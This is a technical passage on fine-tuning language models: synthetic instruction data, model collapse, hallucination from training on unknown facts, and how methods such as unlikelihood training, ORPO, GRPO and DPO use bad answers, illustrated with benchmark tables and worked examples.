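Some of Sun and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained their own Alpaca-style model from LLaMA 65B and tested it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. It answered 47% of the questions truthfully, compared with 60% for DaVinci003 and 57% for LLaMA 65B before fine-tuning. Training on a more truthful model's outputs seems to have made LLaMA less truthful. The base model's score came from another team, so differences in the test prompts could explain part of the drop.

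The 2023 conclusion applies less well to data that target a skill. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions to the card game, it learned to solve far more puzzles, not just to imitate its teacher's style. General chat data contain relatively little that could teach a model to reason.

### Principles in place of a teacher

Sun and colleagues wanted good answers without copying an existing assistant. They wrote a prompt with 16 principles, on topics such as ethics, candour and outdated knowledge, and five examples of how to apply them. In one example, the user asks who the US president is in 2025. The assistant writes a private note that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candour and outdated knowledge apply. It then tells the user it can't predict the answer.

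For each generated request, LLaMA 65B wrote a note and an answer in the same way. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the requests and answers, leaving out the principles, worked examples and notes. The resulting model, Dromedary, could follow the principles without the prompt, which was more than 1,700 tokens long. It also did better on alignment benchmarks than the original LLaMA did with the full prompt.

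The largest improvement was in recognising harmless answers. In the HHH Eval test, a model picks the better of two written answers. On the items about harm, LLaMA 65B was right 71% of the time, the Alpaca-style model 76%, Dromedary 91% and ChatGPT 95%. On the items about honesty, Dromedary rose only from 72% to 74%. Picking the safer of two answers is easier than writing one, so the test is weak evidence of how Dromedary would respond to a harmful request. Sun and colleagues also saw Dromedary invent facts, which broke its own principles.

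Dromedary's answers were often too short, so Sun and colleagues added another round of SFT on longer ones. The share of its TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 57% to 61%, but the share that were true fell from 74% to 72%. Its overall score on HHH Eval also fell, from 85% to 83%. They called this loss a "verbose tax" and did not establish its cause.

### Answers written by people

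Instruction backtranslation starts with existing text and writes an instruction that the text would answer. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA on the 3,200 human instruction pairs in reverse, so that it learned to predict the request from the answer. They then used it to write instructions for 502,133 passages from web pages. For a passage about repotting a cactus, the model might write "How do I repot a cactus without hurting it?"

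Many web passages make poor answers, and some of the generated requests didn't fit their passages. Li and colleagues therefore had another copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the 3,200 pairs to answer requests, rate every new pair on a five-point scale. They trained an improved model on the best pairs, used it to rate all the pairs again, and trained the final model on the new selection of 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

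Adding more of the top-rated pairs kept improving the model's ability to follow instructions up to about 40,000 pairs, the most Li and colleagues had, but adding more unselected pairs did not improve it. This counts against the idea that a thousand or so good examples are enough, at least when the measure is which answer a judge prefers. In GPT-4's comparisons, LIMA beat DaVinci003 63% of the time, while the new model of the same size beat it 84% of the time. But the selected web passages were on average about 55% longer than the human answers in the original pairs, and GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers.

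Li and colleagues also measured how quickly models improve with more data from different sources. For each source, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on N examples, measured its win rate w against DaVinci003, and fitted

w = α log N + C

A larger α means that each doubling of the data adds more to the win rate.

| Data | Where the answers came from | α |
|---|---|---|
| Selected backtranslation | web pages and people | 6.95 |
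| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Open Assistant | people | 4.43 |
| Alpaca | DaVinci003 | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | research datasets | 0.22 |

Alpaca-GPT4 uses Alpaca's requests with new answers from GPT-4, and each doubling added about 2.7 times as much. This is consistent with the finding that rewritten answers improved Self-Instruct. The size of the advantage is uncertain because GPT-4 was also the judge and may rate answers that resemble its own more highly.

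Much of the model's gain again came from easier access to what it already knew. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base model, LLaMA 65B, scored 54.8 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and the backtranslation model scored 59.0. With five worked examples, the base model scored 63.4.

### Reaching more kinds of request

Better answers don't help with requests that never appear in the data. To fill some of these gaps, Sun and colleagues listed 20 types of question that a fixed model can't answer or may get wrong, such as questions about future events, live information or the law. The base model proposed topics for each type, and a further prompt turned each pair of type and topic into new requests. For example, "water" and "future events" could produce a question about next summer's reservoir levels. Sun and colleagues called these requests adversarial, but their example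 types concern the limits of a model's knowledge, not harm. A developer who wanted varied harmful requests would have to list types of harm in the same way.

Web pages broaden coverage without such a list because people have written about so many subjects. Li and colleagues found that the generated requests added variety, especially among less common tasks. On 251 test prompts, the extra data fixed 41 failures made by a model trained on only the 3,200 human pairs, mostly on requests for information or advice. The final model still failed at unusual formats, such as pictures made from typed characters.

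Magpie relies on the markers in the chat template. If a developer gives an assistant only the marker that opens the user's turn, the assistant writes a request, because that is the most probable continuation. The developer then adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and the assistant answers the request it wrote.

Because the method uses no seed tasks, the requests aren't shaped by the interests of whoever would have written them. They still depend on which requests the assistant is likely to generate, and so on how its developers trained it. *Magpie* reports that SFT on this data beat SFT on earlier public datasets. After a further stage of preference optimisation, Llama 3 models trained this way also beat a version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. That benchmark measures which answer a judge model prefers, so the result doesn't show whether the models also became more accurate. The method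 also requires a finished assistant, so it doesn't show how to build the first one.

### Repeating the process

Repeatedly training models on model-written examples, in the hope of improving them each time, risks model collapse, in which the models gradually lose quality and variety. For example, if a model writes 90 easy percentage problems for every 10 about timetables, the next model gets more practice at percentages and may write even fewer timetable problems.

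Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, ran five rounds of this process with small instruction-tuned models. In each round, the current model wrote new problems, and a stronger outside model checked and standardised the answers. The researchers added the results to an initial human dataset and fine-tuned the original model again on everything collected so far. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

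| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data plus Self-Instruct | Human data plus KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

For all five models, adding Self-Instruct examples cancelled more than half of the gain from the human data. None of the models collapsed outright, but that was unlikely anyway because the human data stayed in the training set. On school mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues found that training on the model's own examples improved skills that were already strong, such as handling money, and weakened poor ones, such as algebra, which they call a "polarization of competence". A language model labelled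 the skills that each problem required and no expert checked the labels, so the results for individual skills are less certain than the overall scores.

KITE, their own method, counters the narrowing in three ways. It estimates which skills the model lacks and prompts it for problems that need them. It also makes unlikely words more probable while the model writes the problems. If a word has probability q and is the r-th most likely choice, its new probability is proportional to q × r^α. With α = 1, for example, three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Finally, KITE samples several answers to each problem and keeps the problems whose answers disagree moderately. Full agreement suggests that the model has nothing to learn from the problem or is confidently wrong, while very wide disagreement suggests that the problem is too hard.

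KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average, and one model kept improving for nine rounds, though more slowly towards the end. Prompting for weak skills made the most difference. Without it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. The differences are small, and the published table gives some reason for caution. For two of the models, a rival method has exactly the same four scores as human data alone, which would be very unlikely if the training data differed.

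The experiment also can't show whether the models could improve entirely by themselves, because the stronger outside model corrected the answers for every method. The results only show how well the models wrote problems. Checking the answers would be much harder for requests such as advice or help with a difficult email.

### When coverage is worth the errors

Generated examples can cover new kinds of input but teach the wrong answers to them. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, worked out this trade-off for a linear model, which is far simpler than a language model. Under some further simplifying conditions, the value of generated data about one kind of input is

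V = w [σ²s − τ²s(1 − s) − η²s²]

Here s is the share of the information about this kind of input that comes from generated examples, and w is how much this kind of input matters for the target task. σ² measures the random error in the real answers, and τ² measures the extra random error in the generated ones. η² measures the generated answers' consistent error, such as always applying last year's tax rate. Consistent error counts for more when there is more real data, because the real examples alone would then have given a more accurate result.

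The benefit of generated data grows in proportion to its share, s, but the damage from consistent error grows with s². Suppose σ² is 1 and τ² is 0.2. If η² is 0.5, more generated data always helps. If η² is 1, the best share is 50%. If η² is 3, the best share is 14%, and above 29% the model does worse than it would with no generated data. Consistent mistakes are therefore worse than random ones, which partly cancel out as the data grow.

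Ba and colleagues also proved that if no real example covers a kind of input, it is impossible to tell from the generated answers alone whether they are consistently wrong. This limits the whole approach, because developers most want generated data for the kinds of request they have no examples of. They need at least a few trusted answers for each new kind of request.

Their practical method, TATC, therefore estimates how training on each generated example would change the model's loss on a small set of trusted examples. It then takes the examples with the best estimated effects and picks those that cover inputs missing from the data so far.

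They tested TATC on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, choosing from 4,096 generated solutions, 65% of which were verified as correct. With 128 solutions chosen for coverage alone, the model solved 85.19% of 1,024 school mathematics problems. With 128 chosen by TATC, it solved 87.34%, about 22 more problems. The best rival method reached 86.07% and matched TATC when both chose 512 solutions.

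TATC doesn't need a program to check answers, so developers could try it on open-ended requests. But loss on trusted examples may be a poor guide to answer quality there, since LIMA's answers improved while its loss on held-out examples got worse.

### What happens to the rejected answers

More varied requests address the complaint that SFT generalises poorly, because they add new kinds of input to the training data. Filtering does much less to address the complaint that SFT lacks negative feedback. Li and colleagues selected 41,821 pairs and discarded about 460,000 others, from which the final model learned nothing. The ratings identified bad pairs, but SFT could use them only to leave those pairs out. A stricter filter would keep more errors out of the training data, but it wouldn't teach the model to avoid the errors it already makes.

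## What does a model miss when it sees only good answers?

During SFT, a bad answer that starts like a good one can become more likely, even though it never appears in the training data. Wrong answers contain useful information, at least for choosing among given options. The best-documented harm is that prolonged training on examples that state facts the base model doesn't know makes it give more false answers, even to questions it used to get right. But developers can prevent much of this by choosing the good answers more carefully, without any negative feedback.

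### What the loss does to the other tokens

If token i has logit z_i, its probability is p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). When the example's next token is y, the gradient of the loss at that position, meaning how fast the loss rises with each logit, is

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1[i = y]

SFT raises the logit of the example token and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. It therefore lowers the most likely alternatives the most, whether they are good or bad.

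Suppose the request is to name a prime number below ten, and the example answer is "Seven". If training could move each logit separately, one step of size 1 would have these effects:

| Token | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven (the example) | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.55 |
| Five (also correct) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Nine (wrong) | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

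Training on "Seven" lowered the probability of "Five", an equally good answer, more than that of "Nine", a wrong one, because "Five" was more likely to begin with. "Nine" was 75% as likely as "Five" before the training step and 83% as likely after it. Negative feedback on "Nine" would have lowered only the probability of "Nine" and raised the probabilities of both correct answers.

Over many examples, the effect is less arbitrary. "Five" will sometimes be the example answer and "Nine" never will, so training directly raises the probability of correct answers but not of wrong ones. But most SFT sets have one answer per request, so the model has to infer from other requests which other answers would have been acceptable. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that RL generalises better because it also learns from bad and neutral answers. They point out that supervised training could use bad answers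 too, although SFT normally doesn't.

### How a bad answer can gain

Answers often share their opening words. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a coat. The right answer is "Within 30 days" and a bad one is "Within 90 days". Training on the right answer might change the probabilities like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The answer starts with "Within" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
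| "30 days" follows "Within" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "90 days" follows "Within" | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Whole right answer | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Whole bad answer | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Training lowered the probability of "90 days" at the point where the model chooses between it and "30 days". The full wrong answer still became three and a half times as likely, because the model now usually starts with the word that both answers share. Whether customers are worse off depends on what the model did before. If it mostly rambled, they now get both the right and the wrong answer far more often.

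A pilot study in *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) had a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small Meta model, on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two replies to the same conversation. Both the preferred and the rejected replies became more likely, and some rejected replies ended up more likely than the preferred ones. They concluded that the model had learned to write dialogue, which both kinds of reply have in common, and that the loss had not penalised the rejected replies. They proposed adding such a penalty to SFT.

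The study used one model with 350 million parameters, which had a lot to learn about dialogue. A larger model that already writes good dialogue might raise the probability of rejected replies less. A rejected reply is also only the one people liked less, and it may be perfectly acceptable, so a rise in its probability doesn't prove that the model got worse.

### Using wrong answers as a contrast

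Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested how much a model can gain from wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They trained one copy of a model on questions with the right answers, which is ordinary SFT, and another copy on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a new question, they scored each option by

score = log P(option | question, SFT model) − log P(option | question, contrast model)

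and picked the highest. Suppose the question is which substance is a compound, and the SFT model slightly prefers "salt water" (−1.0) to the correct "table salt" (−1.2). If the contrast model gives them −0.6 and −1.5, the scores become −0.4 and +0.3, and "table salt" wins.

The main benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the other was HellaSwag. The accuracies were, in per cent:

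| Model and benchmark | Before training | SFT | SFT with contrast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

The contrast model needed very little data. On ARC-Challenge, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the right answers added less than one point to SFT. The contrast worked about as well when the base model, without fine-tuning, replaced the SFT model. A few hundred wrong answers can't teach the science needed to answer other questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already had the knowledge, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis. SFT had made the right options more likely but had hardly reduced the probability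 of plausible wrong ones.

They also tried three kinds of wrong answer. Near misses (wrong options for the same question) helped most, and answers taken from other science questions helped less. Even unrelated text from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy to about 70%, almost four points above SFT alone.

Some of the gain must come from the subtraction itself, because unrelated text such as "is playing the piano" can't teach a model which substances are compounds. When options are scored by probability, a wrong one in common words can outscore a right one in rare words, and subtracting a second model's score cancels some of that advantage. The unrelated text accounts for about a quarter of the 15-point gain over SFT, and the rest required wrong answers that were closer to the questions.

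That remainder could still arise because test writers phrase wrong options differently from right ones and the contrast model learned to spot the difference. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, which makes a score of 96% there less impressive. On ARC-Challenge, wrong options taken from other questions should be phrased in the same way as near misses, yet they helped less, so phrasing is probably not the whole explanation. A useful further control would be a contrast model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong options. If it did as well, the gain would have little to do with the options being wrong.

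We can also learn little about assistants from the experiment. Neither copy received negative feedback, since the contrast model learned wrong answers through ordinary SFT and the subtraction happened only at test time. Hamdan and Yuret note that the pair of models is hard to use for writing text and suggest using it to check answers.

Some evidence comes from models that write text. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares SFT with preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Preference tuning produced larger gains, even though a 3-billion-parameter model wrote its better answers and a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the answers used for SFT. The model apparently learned something from the contrast between two answers that it did not learn from better examples alone. But the comparison favours preference tuning, because it used whichever preference dataset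 had given the best results at each level of quality.

### Demonstrating facts the model doesn't have

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) gives two reasons why good examples might not be enough, one of which comes from learning theory. A careless teacher who only gives demonstrations can mislead a learner by leaving out an important case, but a learner who can propose answers and hear that they are wrong will eventually discover the mistake. Suppose every example answer ends with a reference to a real paper. The model might learn to cite real papers, or it might learn to end with something that looks like a citation, since both habits fit the examples. If the model tries an invented citation and the scorer notices, the low score rules out the second habit.

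Goldberg considers the other reason more important, and credits it to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Goldberg's summary is that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory, not to creative writing or tasks where the prompt contains the facts. Developers usually can't tell which facts the model has already learned. SFT therefore teaches the model to use facts it has, but also rewards it for giving answers that depend on facts it lacks. At best the model memorises each missing fact, and at worst it learns a general habit of answering confidently without the facts.

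The same problem arises when a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. The student learns to state facts that only the teacher has learned, and may also learn to say "I don't know" to questions that it could have answered but the teacher couldn't.

RL can discourage guessing by giving low scores to the model's own invented answers, but the scores have to be set carefully. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, guessing would have a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the model had any chance of being right. RL also can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with some SFT first.

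A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that in the InstructGPT study, SFT models made things up less often than either the base or RLHF models. But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks that Goldberg's argument excludes, such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts.

### Testing the argument on facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first estimated which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. One such fact was that Benedict is located in Hubbard County.

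Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten passes, the unknown facts did almost no damage because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on new questions had fallen. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had always got right fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

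A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. Among known facts, training on those the model sometimes got right worked best, giving 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for those it always got right.

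The model also got worse at types of question that were not in the training data. Training it on locations it did not know, for instance, could make it worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman and Goldberg had argued.

### A habit of guessing or damaged memories

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but came to favour a different explanation. In the main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it knew before training peaked at 93%, then fell to 78%. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

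They suspected that new facts were interfering with old ones stored in a similar way. To test this, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on either kind teaches the model to state something it has no grounds for, so a general habit of guessing should do equal damage with both.

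The damage was very unequal. With a million invented places, realistic names cost the model 39 points on real places it had known, while random labels cost at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues also made names that were partly random. With 10,000 places of each kind, the loss grew steadily with how closely the model's internal representation of the names resembled that of real cities:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy (points) |
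|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One random token | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

On this account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names in similar ways. This forgetting resembles the drift that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, and the remedy was similar. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, kept a frozen copy, and then penalised KL divergence from that copy while teaching the new facts. This reduced forgetting from 15 points to about 2 without using any bad answers, and the model still learned the new facts.

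They also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, which are closer to ordinary instruction data. Ordinary SFT slightly lowered accuracy on facts the model had known, from 82.0% to 79.5%, while training with the penalty raised it to 85.2%.

These tests don't refute Schulman and Goldberg, whose argument is mostly about whether a model admits it doesn't know or makes something up when asked a question it could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously got the question right, so a model that moved from hesitant wrong answers to confident ones would score the same in their experiment. The model might also have learned to guess only when it saw a random label.

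### Matching the answers to what the model knows

Goldberg's argument depends on developers not knowing what the model knows, but Gekhman and colleagues had shown that they can estimate it. Developers can then leave out the unknown facts or replace those answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried the replacement on a dataset that was half unknown facts. Combining accuracy with the share of questions answered gives these results, in per cent of all test questions:

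| Answers to the unknown half | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The replacement cut wrong answers by more than half but also lowered correct answers by four to seven points. The model learned this from good examples alone, so SFT can teach a model to abstain if the examples match what it knows. However, the questions were short and factual, and the test used the same types of question as the training data.

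In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to open-ended instructions. They took 3,468 human-written answers and split each into separate claims. For each claim that depended on factual knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen3-4B-Base answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if Qwen gave a matching answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79% of the claims passed. The other model then rewrote each answer without its unknown claims. If too little was left, it replaced the answer with a refusal based on missing knowledge rather than harm.

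Becker and colleagues compared this method with others by asking the fine-tuned models for 500 short biographies and checking the claims against Wikipedia:

| SFT data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Claims the model finds unlikely removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
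| Unknown claims removed by questioning | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Questioning gave the most reliable answers, but the model refused to write half the biographies and made only half as many supported claims. Its score on a common summary metric rose from 34 to 76, which greatly exaggerates the improvement because the metric counts every refusal as fully accurate. Removing the claims that the model rated unlikely was less thorough, cutting unsupported claims by about a third, but it hardly changed the number of supported ones. Using the base model's own answers didn't help because they contain its mistakes.

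Another of their experiments bears more directly on the habit of guessing. Becker and colleagues made three versions of the data with the same requests, the same number of ordinary answers and the same 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims they kept:

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
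| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers contained no unknown claims learned to refuse often. The model trained on answers in which half the claims were known did no better than the one trained on answers in which none were. This fits Schulman and Goldberg's account well, because the examples of stating unknown facts seem to have cancelled out the examples of declining to answer. Interference between memories wouldn't obviously affect how often a model refuses. However, Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one small model, and the answers also became somewhat shorter as the share of known claims fell.

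Matching the data to the model also increased false refusals. In one test, half the questions were unanswerable because they contained invented concepts. The model refused 79% of these, up from 51% with ordinary SFT, but it also refused 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. On IFEval, it refused 30 of 541 instructions, mostly requests for creative writing that didn't require factual knowledge.

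The method also takes a lot of work, and each new base model needs a new set of answers because it has learned different facts. A method that takes less work may be enough. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that, late in training, adding a small number of facts the model has already learned reduces hallucinations, and this doesn't require checking the whole dataset.

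Training with negative feedback can produce similar caution. Becker and colleagues tested the versions of OLMo 3 7B released after each training stage and found that the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after preference optimisation and 51.8% after RL. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. When they applied their own SFT on matched answers to the same base model, it reached 47.3% with 120 refusals. On a broader set of 500 topics, their SFT model scored 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the final RL version. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but the results are evidence against Goldberg's claim that truthful answers require RL.

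## How can bad answers be used in training, and what does that gain?

Training can make bad answers less likely, and this works well in mathematics. In one experiment, penalising a model's wrong answers, without rewarding its right ones, improved it about as much as full RL. But some common methods of penalising bad answers can do damage by making good answers less likely too. Some of the gains that researchers credit to bad answers come from turning them into corrections, or even from training the model to copy them unchanged, rather than from penalties.

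### One multiplier for each answer

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wrote SFT, rejection sampling, RL and preference training in a common form. Each method moves the model's parameters in the direction

E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t c · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where |y| is the number of tokens in answer y, and E is the average over the training prompts and answers. The methods differ in where the answers come from and in the multiplier c, which Shao and colleagues call the gradient coefficient. A positive c makes an answer more likely, a negative c makes it less likely, and zero leaves it out of training.

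In SFT, c is always 1. In rejection sampling, it is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO, the RL algorithm that the same paper introduced, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward r with the others:

c = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This leaves out a small term that holds the model near its starting point. Suppose the prompt asks what 12 pens cost at three for £2, and the model writes two right answers and two wrong ones. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5:

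| Answer | Reward | c in SFT on all four | c in rejection sampling | c in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × £2 = £8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Six pens cost £4, so 12 cost £8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × £2 = £24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so £4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

SFT would normally train on a teacher's answer instead of these four, but if a wrong answer gets into the data, SFT reinforces it like any other. Under rejection sampling, the wrong answers lose probability only because the right ones gain it. GRPO lowers the probability of the wrong answers directly.

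The size of GRPO's penalty for a wrong answer depends on the other answers in the group. With three right answers and one wrong one, c is 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so c is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *Know What You Know* (2026) proposes starting every answer in such a group at −1, then adjusting the penalty for the model's uncertainty.

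In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Shao and colleagues found that GRPO beat rejection sampling even when both kept sampling from the current model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalising bad answers, because their version of GRPO also used graded scores from a reward model, while rejection sampling treated all right answers alike.

### Adding a penalty to SFT

Unlikelihood training, which Hong and colleagues credit to work from 2019, adds a penalty to the SFT loss for each unwanted token. If the model gives that token probability p, the penalty is

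−log(1 − p)

Unlikelihood training penalises a model for giving probability p to an unwanted word. The penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. Researchers have used it to stop models repeating themselves, by treating words from the recent text as unwanted.

A cruder penalty would reverse the sign of the SFT loss, so that c is −1. The two methods push down the unwanted token's logit by very different amounts:

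| Probability of the unwanted token | Push with unlikelihood | Push with c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As a token becomes rare, unlikelihood training pushes against it less, but the reversed loss pushes harder. On a fixed set of bad answers, the reversed loss would keep changing the model long after the model had stopped giving those answers. RL partly avoids this because it penalises only what the model still writes.

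A list of unwanted tokens works for repetition but not for a misleading answer made of ordinary words. Hong and colleagues' method, ORPO, compares a preferred answer, y_w, with a rejected one, y_l:

L = L_SFT(y_w) − λ log σ( log [odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)] )

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

Here P(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't count as unlikely just because they are long. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

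Suppose P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, and λ is 0.1, one of the values Hong and colleagues used. The multiplier c is then about 1.08 for the preferred answer and −0.07 for the rejected one, so ORPO is still mostly SFT.

Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat DaVinci003's in 72% of comparisons after ORPO, 48% after SFT, and 51% after SFT followed by direct preference optimisation. The rival methods may have had poor settings, though, since they produced answers that were impossible to evaluate when applied to Llama 2 7B.

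### How direct preference optimisation can lower both answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs but compares the model with a frozen copy, π_ref, usually the SFT model it started from:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The multiplier is +s for the preferred answer and −s for the rejected one. At the start of training, s is β/2, and it shrinks as the model separates the two answers.

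The loss depends only on how far apart the answers are, so the preferred one doesn't have to become more likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate the problem with a preferred answer that starts at probability 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. From there, the model might change in either of these ways:

| | Start | Intended result | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
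| Preferred answer | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rejected answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| All other answers | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.799 |
| DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.517 |

The failed case has the lower loss, even though the model now gives the preferred answer half as often as before and mostly gives answers that nobody has compared with others. The penalty on the rejected answer has barely weakened, since s has fallen only from 0.050 to 0.040.

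Cho and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fall when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. They infer that probability moved to answers in neither group, and they observed this directly in a toy system with four possible answers per prompt. The evidence from the language model is weaker because any two recorded answers are a tiny share of everything it could write, so the probability may have gone to close paraphrases of the preferred answer.

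One common fix adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer to DPO's loss. At typical settings, this term pushes up the preferred answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and in a test by Cho and colleagues the model drifted far from its starting point. Their fix, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss, π(y_l | x), with the average of its probabilities under the current model and the frozen copy. This average can't fall below half its starting value, so once the rejected answer is rare, the loss can improve only if the preferred answer becomes more likely.

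These are the scores on IFEval, the test of exact instructions, after training on UltraFeedback:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.03 | not reported |
| SFT, then DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| SFT, then DPO plus the SFT loss | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| SFT, then Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

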